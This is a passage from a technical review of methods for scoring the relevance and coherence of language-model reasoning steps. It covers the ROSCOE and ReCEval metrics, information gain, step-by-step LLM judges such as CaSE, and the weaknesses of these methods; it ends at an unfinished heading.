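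When the verifier finds an error, it sends the model a description of the error and how to fix it. Across five small open models and three benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 76.7% to 85.6%. Asking the models to check their own steps instead lowered it to 75.2%. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 86.7% to 90.0% on a sample of 300 questions, but got slightly worse on the hardest of the three benchmarks.

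These scores are for final answers, so they don't show how often the verifier judged a step correctly. The verifier may also have helped by suggesting what to do next. In tests with three of the models, advice on how to fix a step worked almost as well without an explanation of the error as with one, while the explanation alone worked less well. To use such a verifier as a test, an evaluator should compare its verdicts with human labels for the same steps.

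### Where these checks fail

The reference material often lacks a fact that the rationale needs. Kwon and colleagues looked for a supported path to the correct answer for every question in three widely used benchmarks, using the passages that were supposed to contain the evidence. They found none for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. For example, one question asks where the composer of a film score died. The passages identify him as Erich Wolfgang Korngold and give the year of his death, 1957, but not the place, so a rationale that correctly named the place would fail the check.

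Some of the flagged questions did have a path. For one of them, the passages say that a newspaper group based in Karachi sponsors a peace initiative, which is all the question requires, but the program missed that path. Kwon and colleagues don't report how common such mistakes were, so the share of questions without a path could be lower than the share flagged. A tester should check whether the reference answer passes before blaming a rationale for failing.

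Namesakes can cause the opposite problem by making a broken path look connected. One benchmark question is about where the painter of an allegory of Isabella d'Este's coronation died. The painter was Lorenzo Costa the Elder, but the supporting passage about Mantua describes his grandson, Lorenzo Costa the Younger. A program that compared only the words "Lorenzo Costa" would join the two triples. Places can be confused in the same way. For another question, the evidence was about the Piedmont region of North Carolina, but the answer depended on the one in Virginia. Knowledge-graph identifiers prevent such mistakes only if the program chooses the right one, so for common names it's worth also comparing dates, occupations or locations.

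True but unneeded facts pass a fact check, and they also pass the check on links if they are about an entity in the question. Finding them requires comparing the rationale with the path needed to answer the question. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for 1,080 responses from six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They counted one hop for each document a model used and compared the total with the number required. Using too many documents was the most persistent fault across models and datasets.

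They also distinguished irrelevant hops before or between the required ones from those that come after. This is useful because a detour after the answer can't have disrupted the reasoning that led to it. A separate label covers unneeded details from a required document, such as the years of death in the rationale about Dambar Shah. But counting documents makes the number of hops depend on how the encyclopedia is divided into pages. The path from Dambar to Rudra would be a single hop if one page covered the whole Shah family, but it could be two if each king had his own page.

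The hardest cases involve facts that a model recalls from memory. One benchmark question asks which film won Lauren Bacall's spouse his only Oscar. The passages say that Humphrey Bogart won for *The African Queen* and that he and Bacall starred together in a radio series, but not that they were married. A rationale that adds that they were married is true and reasons correctly to the answer. It fails under Kwon and colleagues' rule because the passages don't support that step, but it passes under a rule that lets a step introduce a true fact about an entity already named.

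Gu and colleagues' questions, like the one about Dambar Shah, come without documents. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy by 21.9 points when the models could answer all four steps separately, but did not help when they got three of the steps wrong. A rationale can therefore follow the right steps and still contain an invented name, which a reader can detect only by checking an outside source.

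When documents are supposed to contain the answer, the verifier can instead search for the missing evidence. Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question and trained their verifier to write a search query when it detected a gap. On small samples, accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. A tester can run the same search and record one of three results for each recalled fact: a source confirms it, a source contradicts it, or the search finds nothing. Combining the last two would repeat the mistake of treating every unsupported step as false.

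## Scores from embeddings, entailment models and information gain

A tester can also score the text of a rationale directly, rather than working with numbers, graphs or triples. In 2022 and 2023, researchers built such scores from small language models. These scores need only the question and the rationale, not a reference solution, and they take little compute. Most are now of historical interest, though some recent work still uses them.

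The scores rely on three kinds of model. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An entailment model estimates the probability that one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. An ordinary language model can be used to measure how much easier the answer is to predict after a given step.

### Alignment with the question

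The best-known set of these scores comes from Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*. They read model-written reasoning and sorted its faults into nine types, which expert annotators then marked in 200 solutions to GSM8K problems. Applied to Leah's chocolates, the types look like this:

| Error type | Example | GSM8K solutions with this error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | the rationale stops at 74 | 81 |
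| Commonsense | a dozen chocolates is 10 | 58 |
| Coherency | 39 were left, then none were left | 57 |
| Factuality | Leah had 23 chocolates | 56 |
| Redundancy | her sister had 10 more than Leah | 13 |
| Hallucination | their mother brought 6 more | 8 |
| Arithmetic | 74 - 35 = 38 | 7 |
| Grammar | "they has 39 left" | 4 |
| Repetition | two steps give the total | 2 |

Factuality errors and hallucinations are failures of relevance because the step departs from the information given in the question. Missing steps and coherency errors are closest to failures of coherence.

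To measure relevance, Golovneva and colleagues compare each step with every sentence of the question. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. The alignment of step $h_i$ with the question's sentences $s_1, \dots, s_T$ is

$$\text{align}(h_i \to s) = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

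Adding 1 and dividing by 2 puts the result between 0 and 1, so a step with no similarity to any sentence in the question still scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

The step-level faithfulness score is the average alignment over all $N$ steps:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{align}(h_i \to s)$$

Despite its name, this score measures relevance, not whether the rationale describes the computation behind the answer. Because it averages over steps, one irrelevant step lowers it only slightly. If nine steps each have a similarity of 0.8, and so an alignment of 0.9, adding a tenth with a similarity of 0 lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.86.

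The informativeness score adds the opposite direction, from the question to the rationale:

$$\text{informativeness} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{align}(s_t \to h) + \text{faithfulness}\right]$$

The first term resembles query coverage but uses sentences instead of numbers. A rationale can raise either score by repeating the question. For example, if the question has two sentences with a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and the rationale only copies the first, faithfulness is 1. The question's sentences have alignments of 1 and 0.8, which average 0.9, so informativeness is (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95, even though the rationale hasn't solved anything.

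### Contradictions between steps

Two other ROSCOE scores use an entailment model. Self-consistency compares each step with the earlier ones, and source consistency compares it with the question:

$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \max_{j<i}\, p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$$

$$\text{source consistency} = 1 - \max_{i,j}\, p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, s_j)$$

Here $p_{\text{contr}}$ is the probability that two texts contradict each other. Because both scores use the maximum, a single pair with a probability of 0.9 gives the whole rationale a score of 0.1. Golovneva and colleagues chose this rule because a contradiction anywhere undermines the argument. But ten steps form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and the model can misjudge any of them.

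None of these scores is a good test of order. Faithfulness is an average, so shuffling the steps can't change it. The contradiction scores detect only conflicts, and 32 + 42 = 74 doesn't conflict with 74 - 35 = 39 in either order. ROSCOE also includes several scores that detect repeated steps, and one that embeds the whole rationale as a single text and can therefore change with the order.

### How well ROSCOE agreed with labels

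Golovneva and colleagues measured agreement with Somers' D:

$$D = \frac{\tau(X, Y)}{\tau(X, X)}$$

$X$ is the label (whether a rationale contains a certain error), $Y$ is the score, and $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of $X$ and $Y$ across all pairs of rationales. When labels have only two values, many pairs tie, which keeps Kendall's correlation below 1 even for a perfect score. With two sound rationales and two faulty ones, for example, only four of the six pairs differ in their label, so the highest possible correlation is 4/6. Dividing by $\tau(X, X)$, which is also 4/6, raises this to 1.

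$D$ is the probability that a randomly chosen sound rationale scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, minus the probability that it scores lower. Without ties, a $D$ of 0.9 means that the score ranks 95% of such pairs correctly, and a $D$ of 0 means that it does no better than chance.

On reasoning with planted errors, ROSCOE did very well. Its best score had a correlation above 0.9 on four of six datasets, and 0.79 and 0.88 on the other two. The best of the older text-comparison metrics never got above 0.52. But these figures are maxima over error types, and results for the individual types varied widely. On the competition problems of MATH, the best correlations were:

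| Planted error | Embedding scores, off-the-shelf models | Embedding scores, fine-tuned model | Contradiction scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated step | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| One random number | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Shuffled steps | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Removed step | 0.17 | 0.22 | -0.04 |

With off-the-shelf embeddings, the near-perfect figure is for detecting repeated steps, the easiest of these tasks. Fine-tuning greatly improved detection of wrong numbers and shuffled steps, but Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding model on the same kinds of planted errors, taken from the training portions of the same datasets. The gains therefore show that a model can learn to recognize these particular edits, but they do not show that it would recognize the mistakes models make on their own. Removed steps remained hard to detect even after fine-tuning, and missing steps were the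 most common error in the GSM8K solutions.

The scores agreed much less with people's judgments. On GSM8K, the best correlations for the alignment, similarity and contradiction scores, again taking the highest across error types, ranged from about 0.35 to 0.64, depending on the kind of score and the embedding model. The alignment and similarity figures all come from the repetition scores, mostly from their correlation with redundant steps. The 0.64 is one such correlation, and only 13 of the 200 solutions contained a redundant step. The 0.35 is the correlation between self-consistency and factuality errors.

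The faithfulness score, which should have been the most useful test of relevance, barely correlated with the annotators' judgments. With the fine-tuned embeddings, its correlation was 0.01 with both overall quality and factuality errors. This suggests that a math solution's similarity to the question is a poor indicator of whether it uses the question correctly.

The threshold separating sound from altered rationales also varied between datasets, although their scores usually differed clearly within a single dataset. For one score, a threshold of about 0.95 separated rationales with and without a repeated step on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with written explanations. On another science dataset, the same threshold would have flagged almost every rationale, including the sound ones. Somers' D can be high despite this problem, because it depends only on how a score ranks rationales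 within a dataset.

### ReCEval's claims and information gain

Prasad and colleagues tried to improve on ROSCOE in 2023 with ReCEval, which scores correctness and informativeness separately. It divides each step into claims and labels each claim as a premise or the conclusion. The conclusion usually comes last, but words such as "because" and "since" mark the claim after them as a premise. In "They had 74 and ate 35, so 39 were left", the first two claims are premises and the third is the conclusion.

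Correctness then has two parts:

- Within a step, an entailment model estimates the probability that the premises support the conclusion. If they neither support nor contradict it, the step gets a low score.
- Across steps, the score is 1 minus the highest probability that the conclusion contradicts the question or an earlier conclusion.

These checks don't establish where the premises came from. The step "They had 45 and gave away 6, so 39 were left" can pass both, even though the 6 has no source.

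Informativeness is the information gained from a step, meaning how much easier it makes the answer to predict:

$$\text{gain}_i = \log p(\hat{a} \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - \log p(\hat{a} \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

In this formula, $s_1, \dots, s_i$ are the rationale's steps and $\hat{a}$ is its answer. If the answer is a single token and a step raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. A step that repeats an earlier one should have a gain close to zero.

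A low gain is not always a fault. Prasad and colleagues found that every step had a positive gain in 72.7% of the human-written explanations in EntailmentBank, compared with 35% to 39% of explanations to which they had added a useless step. A test that required a positive gain at every step would therefore reject 27% of the human-written explanations.

They also argued that ROSCOE's planted errors had been too easy to detect. Many steps in EntailmentBank copy a sentence from the question. If someone alters a copied sentence, it no longer matches, and its similarity drops sharply whatever the alteration means. In one explanation, changing the copied fact that the Earth is a planet to its opposite lowered a ROSCOE score from 0.86 to 0.24. Negating a conclusion that was not in the question, that the Moon orbits the Earth, lowered it only to 0.67. Prasad and colleagues therefore planted their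 own errors in conclusions like this one:

| Planted error | Best ROSCOE score | ReCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Negation | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Swapped steps | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Exact repetition | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Paraphrased repetition | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| True but irrelevant sentence | 0.54 | 0.67 |

ReCEval was better on every error type except exact repetition. Both methods had trouble with swapped steps, the error closest to incoherence when that means steps in the wrong order.

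With human labels for GSM8K, the correlation with overall quality rose only from 0.28 for ROSCOE to 0.36 for ReCEval. If ties are ignored, ReCEval correctly ranked about 68% of the pairs of solutions that annotators had rated differently, compared with 64% for ROSCOE. Part of this difference depends on the embedding model. The comparison used ROSCOE's fine-tuned embeddings, but Golovneva and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.32 for ROSCOE with an off-the-shelf model.

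The scores could still help to choose among answers. Prasad and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each GSM8K problem from an 11-billion-parameter Google model and kept the one with the best scores. Accuracy was 20.5% with ReCEval and at most 19.0% with ROSCOE, compared with 17.3% when the model wrote one solution by choosing the most likely token at each step.

### Wrong numbers and wrong answers

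An embedding model gives "Leah had 19 chocolates" and "Leah had 32 chocolates" nearly the same embedding, because they share a subject, verb and object and the model is trained to place sentences on the same topic close together. A program that traces operands finds no source for any of the operands in Wang and colleagues' rationale with substituted numbers. An alignment score would probably still rate that rationale as highly relevant, because each sentence closely resembles one in the question.

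The results on MATH fit this explanation. Changing one number at random ruins a solution, but the off-the-shelf embedding scores barely responded.

Entailment models have a better chance of catching a wrong number, since having 19 chocolates contradicts having 32. Source consistency had a correlation of 0.76 with random changes to a number on ASDiv, a set of word problems whose solutions are single equations, but only 0.22 on MATH. One likely reason is that the steps of a longer solution mostly derive new numbers, so a wrong number doesn't contradict any sentence in the question. Prasad and colleagues say they did not design ReCEval for arithmetic errors and suggest using a calculator for those.

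Information gain has a different weakness. It gives a high score to any step that makes the predicted answer more likely, even if that answer is wrong. If a rationale says 74 - 35 = 38 (the correct result is 39) and then answers 38, the faulty subtraction scores highest because it makes that answer almost certain. Measuring the gain towards the correct answer would avoid this, but it would give a high score to a step like 45 - 6 = 39, which reaches the right number by luck. It would also require knowing the correct answer.

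A step's information gain also depends on whether the answer has already been stated. Prasad and colleagues use the same model for both probabilities in the formula, so the gains of all the steps add up to the difference between the first probability and the last. If a rationale opens with "The answer is 39" and then derives it correctly, the opening sentence accounts for most of that total, and the derivation looks uninformative even though it contains all the reasoning.

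### Use in current work

Scores like these remain in use where testers want something cheaper and easier to inspect than a large language model's verdict. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, present ARIA-Rubrics, a method for scoring how models reason about sound recordings. The model has to write four sections, called perception, analysis, reasoning and answer. ARIA is the average of six scores, three of which closely resemble the older ones:

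- an embedding model measures the similarity between neighboring sections, up to the reasoning;
- a language model with 1.5 billion parameters measures how much the analysis and reasoning sections help to predict the correct answer;
- an entailment model estimates whether each section follows from the one before.

The other scores measure whether the sounds the model lists match the recording, whether the sections have any substance, and how much of the vocabulary is about sound.

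The embedding score is the plain cosine similarity, so unrelated sections get 0 instead of 0.5. The information-gain score is 0.5 when a section makes the correct answer neither easier nor harder to predict. Two of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested averaged 0.52 and 0.54 on one benchmark, so these models' reasoning hardly helped to predict the correct answer.

Every model's average entailment score was low, between 0.18 and 0.43. Li and colleagues see this as a general weakness in how the models' reasoning progresses. But an entailment model may give a sensible step a low score, because reasoning about a recording usually makes a conclusion likely without proving it. A high score can also be misleading. In one example, a model failed to detect an Indian accent, described the speech as standard English, and concluded that the speaker was from the United States. Its entailment score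 was 1 because the conclusion fitted the model's description of the recording.

The three older kinds of score each agreed poorly with human ratings. Their rank correlations were 0.30 for similarity, 0.38 for information gain and 0.16 for entailment, and none was statistically significant. The average of all six scores correlated much better, at 0.67. The most useful single score was the check against the recording, at 0.56, which has no counterpart in ROSCOE or ReCEval.

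The human study gives limited support for these figures. The main text reports 45 annotators, but the limitations section reports 9. The significance levels reported for the individual scores are what 18 data points would give, one for each combination of nine models and two benchmarks, so the correlations probably compare averages for whole models. If so, they don't show that ARIA can distinguish between good and bad rationales from the same model.

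These scores take little compute, which makes them useful for a few limited jobs. Repetition scores can find copied or paraphrased steps in a large collection of rationales, and contradiction scores can pick out rationales that deserve a closer look. Either use requires setting the threshold on labeled examples from the same dataset. In arithmetic, a program that extracts numbers takes just as little compute and is far more precise. A language-model judge is usually better for deciding whether a particular step is valid. Lee and Hockenmaier note that on Jacovi and colleagues' REVEAL dataset, an entailment model was more than 10 points behind such judges on validity, although it did well at judging whether a source supported a step.

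## Language models as judges of each step

A language-model judge reads a question, some or all of a rationale, and an instruction, then evaluates each step. Because it can follow wording, it may detect that a rationale about Patricia's hair has nothing to do with Leah's chocolates, which a program that traces numbers misses. A tester can also rewrite the instruction to fit a chosen definition of relevance or coherence. The tester also chooses what the judge sees, how many criteria it scores at once, whether it answers yes or no or uses a scale, and how to combine the step scores.

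### What the judge sees

A judge's prompt may contain the question and the steps up to the one being scored, the whole rationale, or the whole rationale and the correct answer. If the prompt gives 39 as the correct answer, the judge may fail to flag the unexplained 6 in 45 - 6 = 39. Do and colleagues call this effect hindsight bias.

Seeing later steps can also help a judge score earlier ones. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tests this with process reward models, which are trained to score steps. In one setup, the scorer had to pick the best of eight solutions to each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. A scorer that read only from left to right picked a correct solution for 21.2% of problems, and one that read in both directions did so for 24.2%. With 128 solutions to choose from, the figures were 17.2% and 22.4%. These results don't show which scorer judged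 individual steps better, because they only measure how often each picked a correct solution.

### One criterion or several

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses three prompt formats that cover most of the ways to prompt a judge. The judge can see one criterion, see them all and give a verdict on each, or see them all and report only how many the response meets. The last format is a poor fit for reasoning steps because the tester can't know from a result of "1 out of 2" whether the step was irrelevant or incoherent.

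The main argument for separate requests is the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in twelve language models that scored several traits of student essays. The mean residual correlation between traits was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. The effect was either worse than in human raters or not, depending on how the study calibrated the scores.

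Separate requests may not make much difference in practice. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) ran three language models both ways on nine collections of human-labeled essays, dialogues and answers, and reached the same main conclusions either way. None of the collections has labels for the steps of a rationale, though, so a tester with a small labeled sample should try both.

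Two judges that agree about a step may share a mistake, so a second judge also adds less than it would if their errors were independent. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from independent errors.

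### Yes or no, or a scale

A tester has to define only one boundary for a yes/no verdict, but four for a five-point scale. *Autorubric* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of evaluation, has default prompts for both yes/no and multiple-choice criteria. With the yes/no prompt, the judge marks each criterion separately as met or unmet, with a third option for cases it can't decide.

Language models can agree well with people when giving yes/no verdicts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open model decided whether solutions met each of 664 rubric items and named the step responsible. It agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of the verdicts. When both named a step, they chose the same one 80.7% of the time, so the model sometimes matched the human verdict but named a different step.

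A scale can record degrees of quality, which is useful for whole rationales, but its range and the order of its options affect the scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numeric ranges and found that language models' scores agreed most closely with people's on a range from 0 to 5. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges choose some scores more often because of where they appear in the list of options. On its measure of this bias, Gemma-3-27B scored 0.72 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.15. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled the options to counter the bias.

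### Combining the step scores

*VersaPRM* (2025) defines three common ways to turn step scores into one score for the rationale: take the lowest, the last or the average. Multiplying them is another. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) warns that such rules can rank the same rationales differently, as in this constructed example:

| Step scores | Average | Lowest | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three steps at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.73** | 0.90 |
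| ten steps at 0.95 | **0.95** | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99, 0.60, 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.59 | **0.99** |

Each of the three rationales ranks first under at least one rule for combining step scores. Multiplying the scores penalizes length, so ten good steps score below three slightly worse ones. Using only the last step's score ignores the weak step in the middle.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that how to combine the step scores depends on what they mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, using the product or the lowest score is reasonable. If each score estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point, the last score is better, since it already reflects the earlier steps.

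Relevance and coherence may need different rules for combining step scores. A step with an unsupported input can undermine everything after it, so the lowest step score suits coherence. An irrelevant step often does no damage, so an average or a count of irrelevant steps is more informative for relevance. With yes/no verdicts, taking the lowest score means that one failed step fails the whole rationale, which makes the result sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, independently of each other, a sound ten-step rationale would pass about 60% of the time.

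### Causal stepwise evaluation

Do and colleagues' method, causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE), hides everything after the step under review:

$$\text{Eval}_{a}(\text{Step}_k \mid Q, C_{<k}), \qquad C_{<k} = \{\text{Step}_1, \dots, \text{Step}_{k-1}\}$$

Here $a$ is the criterion, $Q$ is the question and $C_{<k}$ is the set of earlier steps. When the judge scores 32 + 42 = 74, it sees the question and the line before it, but not the later subtraction or the answer. "Causal" refers to the order of writing, because the judge sees only what a model has to work from when it writes step $k$. CaSE doesn't test whether the step caused the answer.

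To test the method, Do and colleagues built two benchmarks, MRa-GSM8K and MRa-MATH. Each has 100 solutions by older math models such as MetaMath and WizardMath, and half of the solutions contain at least one invalid step. They hired six experts in mathematics education to label every step as relevant or not and coherent or not, with three experts for each benchmark. The correctness labels came from existing datasets. Afterwards, five of the six experts said that judging relevance and coherence separately from correctness was worthwhile, and one was neutral.

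Seven language models then judged the steps with CaSE and with the whole solution in view. The table gives their agreement with the human labels as macro-F1, averaged here over the two benchmarks. In each cell, the first number is for the whole solution and the second for CaSE:

| Judge | Relevance | Coherence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.40 → 0.66 |
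| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.73 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.77 → 0.80 |

CaSE helped most with correctness, which Do and colleagues consider insufficient by itself. For the four largest judges, the average gain was about 0.05 on correctness but only 0.01 on relevance and coherence. Qwen2.5-32B got slightly worse on coherence. The smallest judge, Phi-3.5-mini, gained the most on all three criteria. Do and colleagues think small models are more easily influenced by later steps.

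That may not be the only reason, because CaSE also has the judge assess one step at a time. If the baseline judge had to assess a whole solution in one response, some of the gain could come from the narrower task. A fairer test would have the judge assess one step at a time in both conditions and vary only whether it can see the later steps. These results give little reason to hide later steps from a strong judge, at least on solutions this short. All seven judges are also much weaker than current models.

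### Why 90% accuracy is not as good as it sounds

With CaSE, GPT-4o's relevance verdicts on MRa-GSM8K had an accuracy of 0.915 but a macro-F1 of 0.737. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the steps that pass and one for the steps that fail, so both groups count equally regardless of size. Accuracy and macro-F1 are usually close when the groups are similar in size, so a gap this large suggests that most steps pass and that the judge is much worse at recognizing the few that fail.

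Suppose 100 of 1,000 steps are irrelevant. A judge finds 45 of those and wrongly flags 45 relevant ones. Its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 is 0.94 on the relevant steps and 0.47 on the irrelevant ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.71. This judge misses more than half of the irrelevant steps, and half of its flags are wrong. A judge that called every step relevant would also be 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47.

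If the published scores pool all steps, GPT-4o's accuracy and macro-F1 imply an F1 of about 0.52 on irrelevant steps. Phi-3.5-mini had an accuracy of 0.896 and a macro-F1 of 0.523 when it saw whole solutions. That implies an F1 of about 0.10, so it found almost none of the irrelevant steps.

Human agreement can mislead in the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step occurred in a legal analysis. But their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 at best, was only 0.14. When one label applies to nearly everything, annotators can agree most of the time without reading carefully. A report on a judge should therefore include how many steps in the sample failed and how many of those the judge found.

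### Whether good steps lead to right answers

Do and colleagues also used their labels to study how relevance and coherence relate to the final answer. Among the MRa-GSM8K solutions with at least one invalid step, those in which every step was still relevant and coherent reached the right answer in 52% of cases, compared with 24% for the rest.

There are only about 50 such solutions, so the difference is uncertain. The percentages would fit 13 of 25 and 6 of 25, a difference of seven solutions. The result also doesn't show that relevance and coherence caused the better outcomes. A solution with only a small mistake may be more likely both to meet the two criteria and to reach the right answer. Do and colleagues could not repeat the comparison on MRa-MATH because every solution in it has a right answer.

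Next, they told two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, to make every step relevant and coherent. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions rose by 1.1 percentage points. That is about four more right answers in 360 attempts (two models, 60 problems and three runs), which could easily be chance.

The change in the reasoning looked bigger. With Qwen-32B-Instruct as the judge, the share of the DeepSeek model's 2024 solutions in which every step was relevant rose from 60.0% to 76.7%, a gain of five problems. For QwQ-32B on the 2025 problems, relevance and coherence each fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem. The prompt asked for the same qualities the judge scored, so some of the improvement may be in how the models presented their reasoning.

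Accuracy rose more when Do and colleagues used CaSE to select training data. They started from 159,000 solutions by a Gemini model, the same pool that supplied s1K, a set of 1,000 examples chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. They made their own set of 1,000 by keeping only solutions in which every step passed for relevance and coherence, then trained models of three sizes on each set:

| Model size | Right answers | All steps coherent | All steps relevant |
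|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 16.7% → 18.9% | 30.0% → 36.7% | 36.7% → 42.2% |
| 8B | 18.9% → 24.4% | 40.0% → 41.1% | 47.8% → 45.6% |
| 32B | 30.0% → 36.7% | 46.7% → 53.3% | 46.7% → 60.0% |

In each cell, the first figure is for s1K. The percentages are consistent with three runs on 30 AIME problems. If that is how they were produced, the gains are two, five and six more right answers out of 90. Do and colleagues also report improvements on MATH and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and improvements over randomly selected examples, so the gains are unlikely to be luck alone. Removing individual bad steps from a different set of examples also helped, but less than selecting whole solutions.

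It's less clear that relevance and coherence caused the improvement. In the human-labeled data, correct solutions mostly met both criteria, so the selection probably also favored correct solutions. A comparison with 1,000 examples selected only for correct steps would help separate the effect of correctness from that of relevance and coherence.

### Three scoring methods from 2026

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, use a judge to compare models rather than to find faulty steps. GPT-4o-mini sees the question, the whole response and the correct answer, then gives the response scores from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. The four names come from Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, except that "faithfulness" replaces validity and here means internal consistency. The combined score is

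$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{d} \frac{s_d - 1}{4}$$

where $s_d$ is the score for criterion $d$. A rationale with the lowest score for coherence and the highest for everything else would still get 0.75.

Each model writes 16 rationales per problem, and the final score counts only the 10% in which the model was most confident, as measured by the probabilities of its least likely words. Of nine models, Qwen2.5-7B ranked first by accuracy but seventh by this score, while a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from eighth to second. On MATH500, two models with the same 63.6% accuracy had scores 16.5 points apart out of 100.

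The coherence score adds little information beyond the faithfulness and utility scores. Across 54 combinations of model and benchmark, these three scores had rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98 with each other. Factuality correlated less strongly with them, at 0.35 to 0.61. Two things could explain the high correlations. The definitions overlap, since missing justification lowers both faithfulness and coherence. The judge also assigns all four scores in one response, so one score may influence the others (a halo effect). The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

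Pathak and colleagues checked the judge against ten people, who labeled 500 responses in total. On a five-point scale, the judge's score was within one point of the human score 78% of the time. That isn't a demanding standard, because two raters who picked scores at random would be that close 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is better evidence that the judge can tell good rationales from bad ones.

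Jiang and colleagues' clinical rubric also uses scores from 1 to 5, but it has separate scales for validity, coherence, efficiency and completeness, with a description of each level. Efficiency, the closest to relevance, covers repetition and clinically irrelevant material, but a response shouldn't lose points for length if the extra text explains uncertainty or safety. When one error affects several scores, raters note it once and list the scores it affected. Readers can then tell one serious mistake from four small ones, which they can't do from Pathak and colleagues' average.

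Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, try to correct for a judge's bias toward its own reasoning. They argue that a model tends to approve of its own text even when the steps don't follow, so asking it to score that text is unreliable. Their method asks it to choose between two continuations instead:

1. Split the rationale after one of its steps.
2. Have the model write a different continuation from the same point with a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept, reordered steps or a contradiction.
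3. Ask which continuation follows better from the first part.

The score is the share of comparisons that the original wins:

$$F = \frac{1}{|E|(L-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\sum_{e \in E} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{original preferred over version with error } e \text{ after step } i\right]$$

$L$ is the number of steps and $E$ is the set of error types. A model wrote both continuations in a similar style, so familiarity should not favor either one. Sun and colleagues multiply $F$ by a second score, which measures the model's confidence that the rationale leads to the correct answer.

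When they used the result to choose among sampled solutions, the full version was best or second-best in 8 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on MATH-500 was 86.6%, compared with 78.7% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but on GSM8K it was 91.8%, compared with 92.4%. The full version needs about three requests per step, while a lighter one needs seven in total and did about as well.

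The prompt for the second score has a slot for the correct answer. If that slot was filled in during selection, the judge could have rejected wrong solutions by their answers alone, and the accuracy gains would be weak evidence of how well the method judges steps.

The comparison also measures only whether a continuation is better than a spoiled one. A judge comparing 45 - 6 = 39 with a deliberately wrong 45 + 6 = 51 may well prefer the first, which has the right answer, even though the 6 has no source in either.

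That step shows how differently the methods treat coherence:

| Method | What coherence means | Effect of the unexplained 6 |
|---|---|---|
| CaSE | the step follows logically from earlier ones | the step should fail |
| Filtered Reasoning Score | steps flow smoothly, with clear progression | lowers the score by an unspecified amount |
| Clinical rubric | premises come before their use, and conclusions connect to evidence | fits level 1 or level 3 |
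| FACT-E | the original continuation beats a spoiled one (called "intra-chain faithfulness") | depends on the spoiled version |

The clinical rubric is ambiguous here because level 1 includes steps that rely on information never introduced, while level 3 allows one notable unexplained transition. A smoothly written rationale could also do well on the Filtered Reasoning Score despite the gap. Conversely, one rationale in Pathak and colleagues' examples finds the wrong greatest common factor, notices the conflict, corrects it and reaches the right answer, but gets 2 out of 5 for coherence and for each of the other three criteria.

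### Two sample instructions

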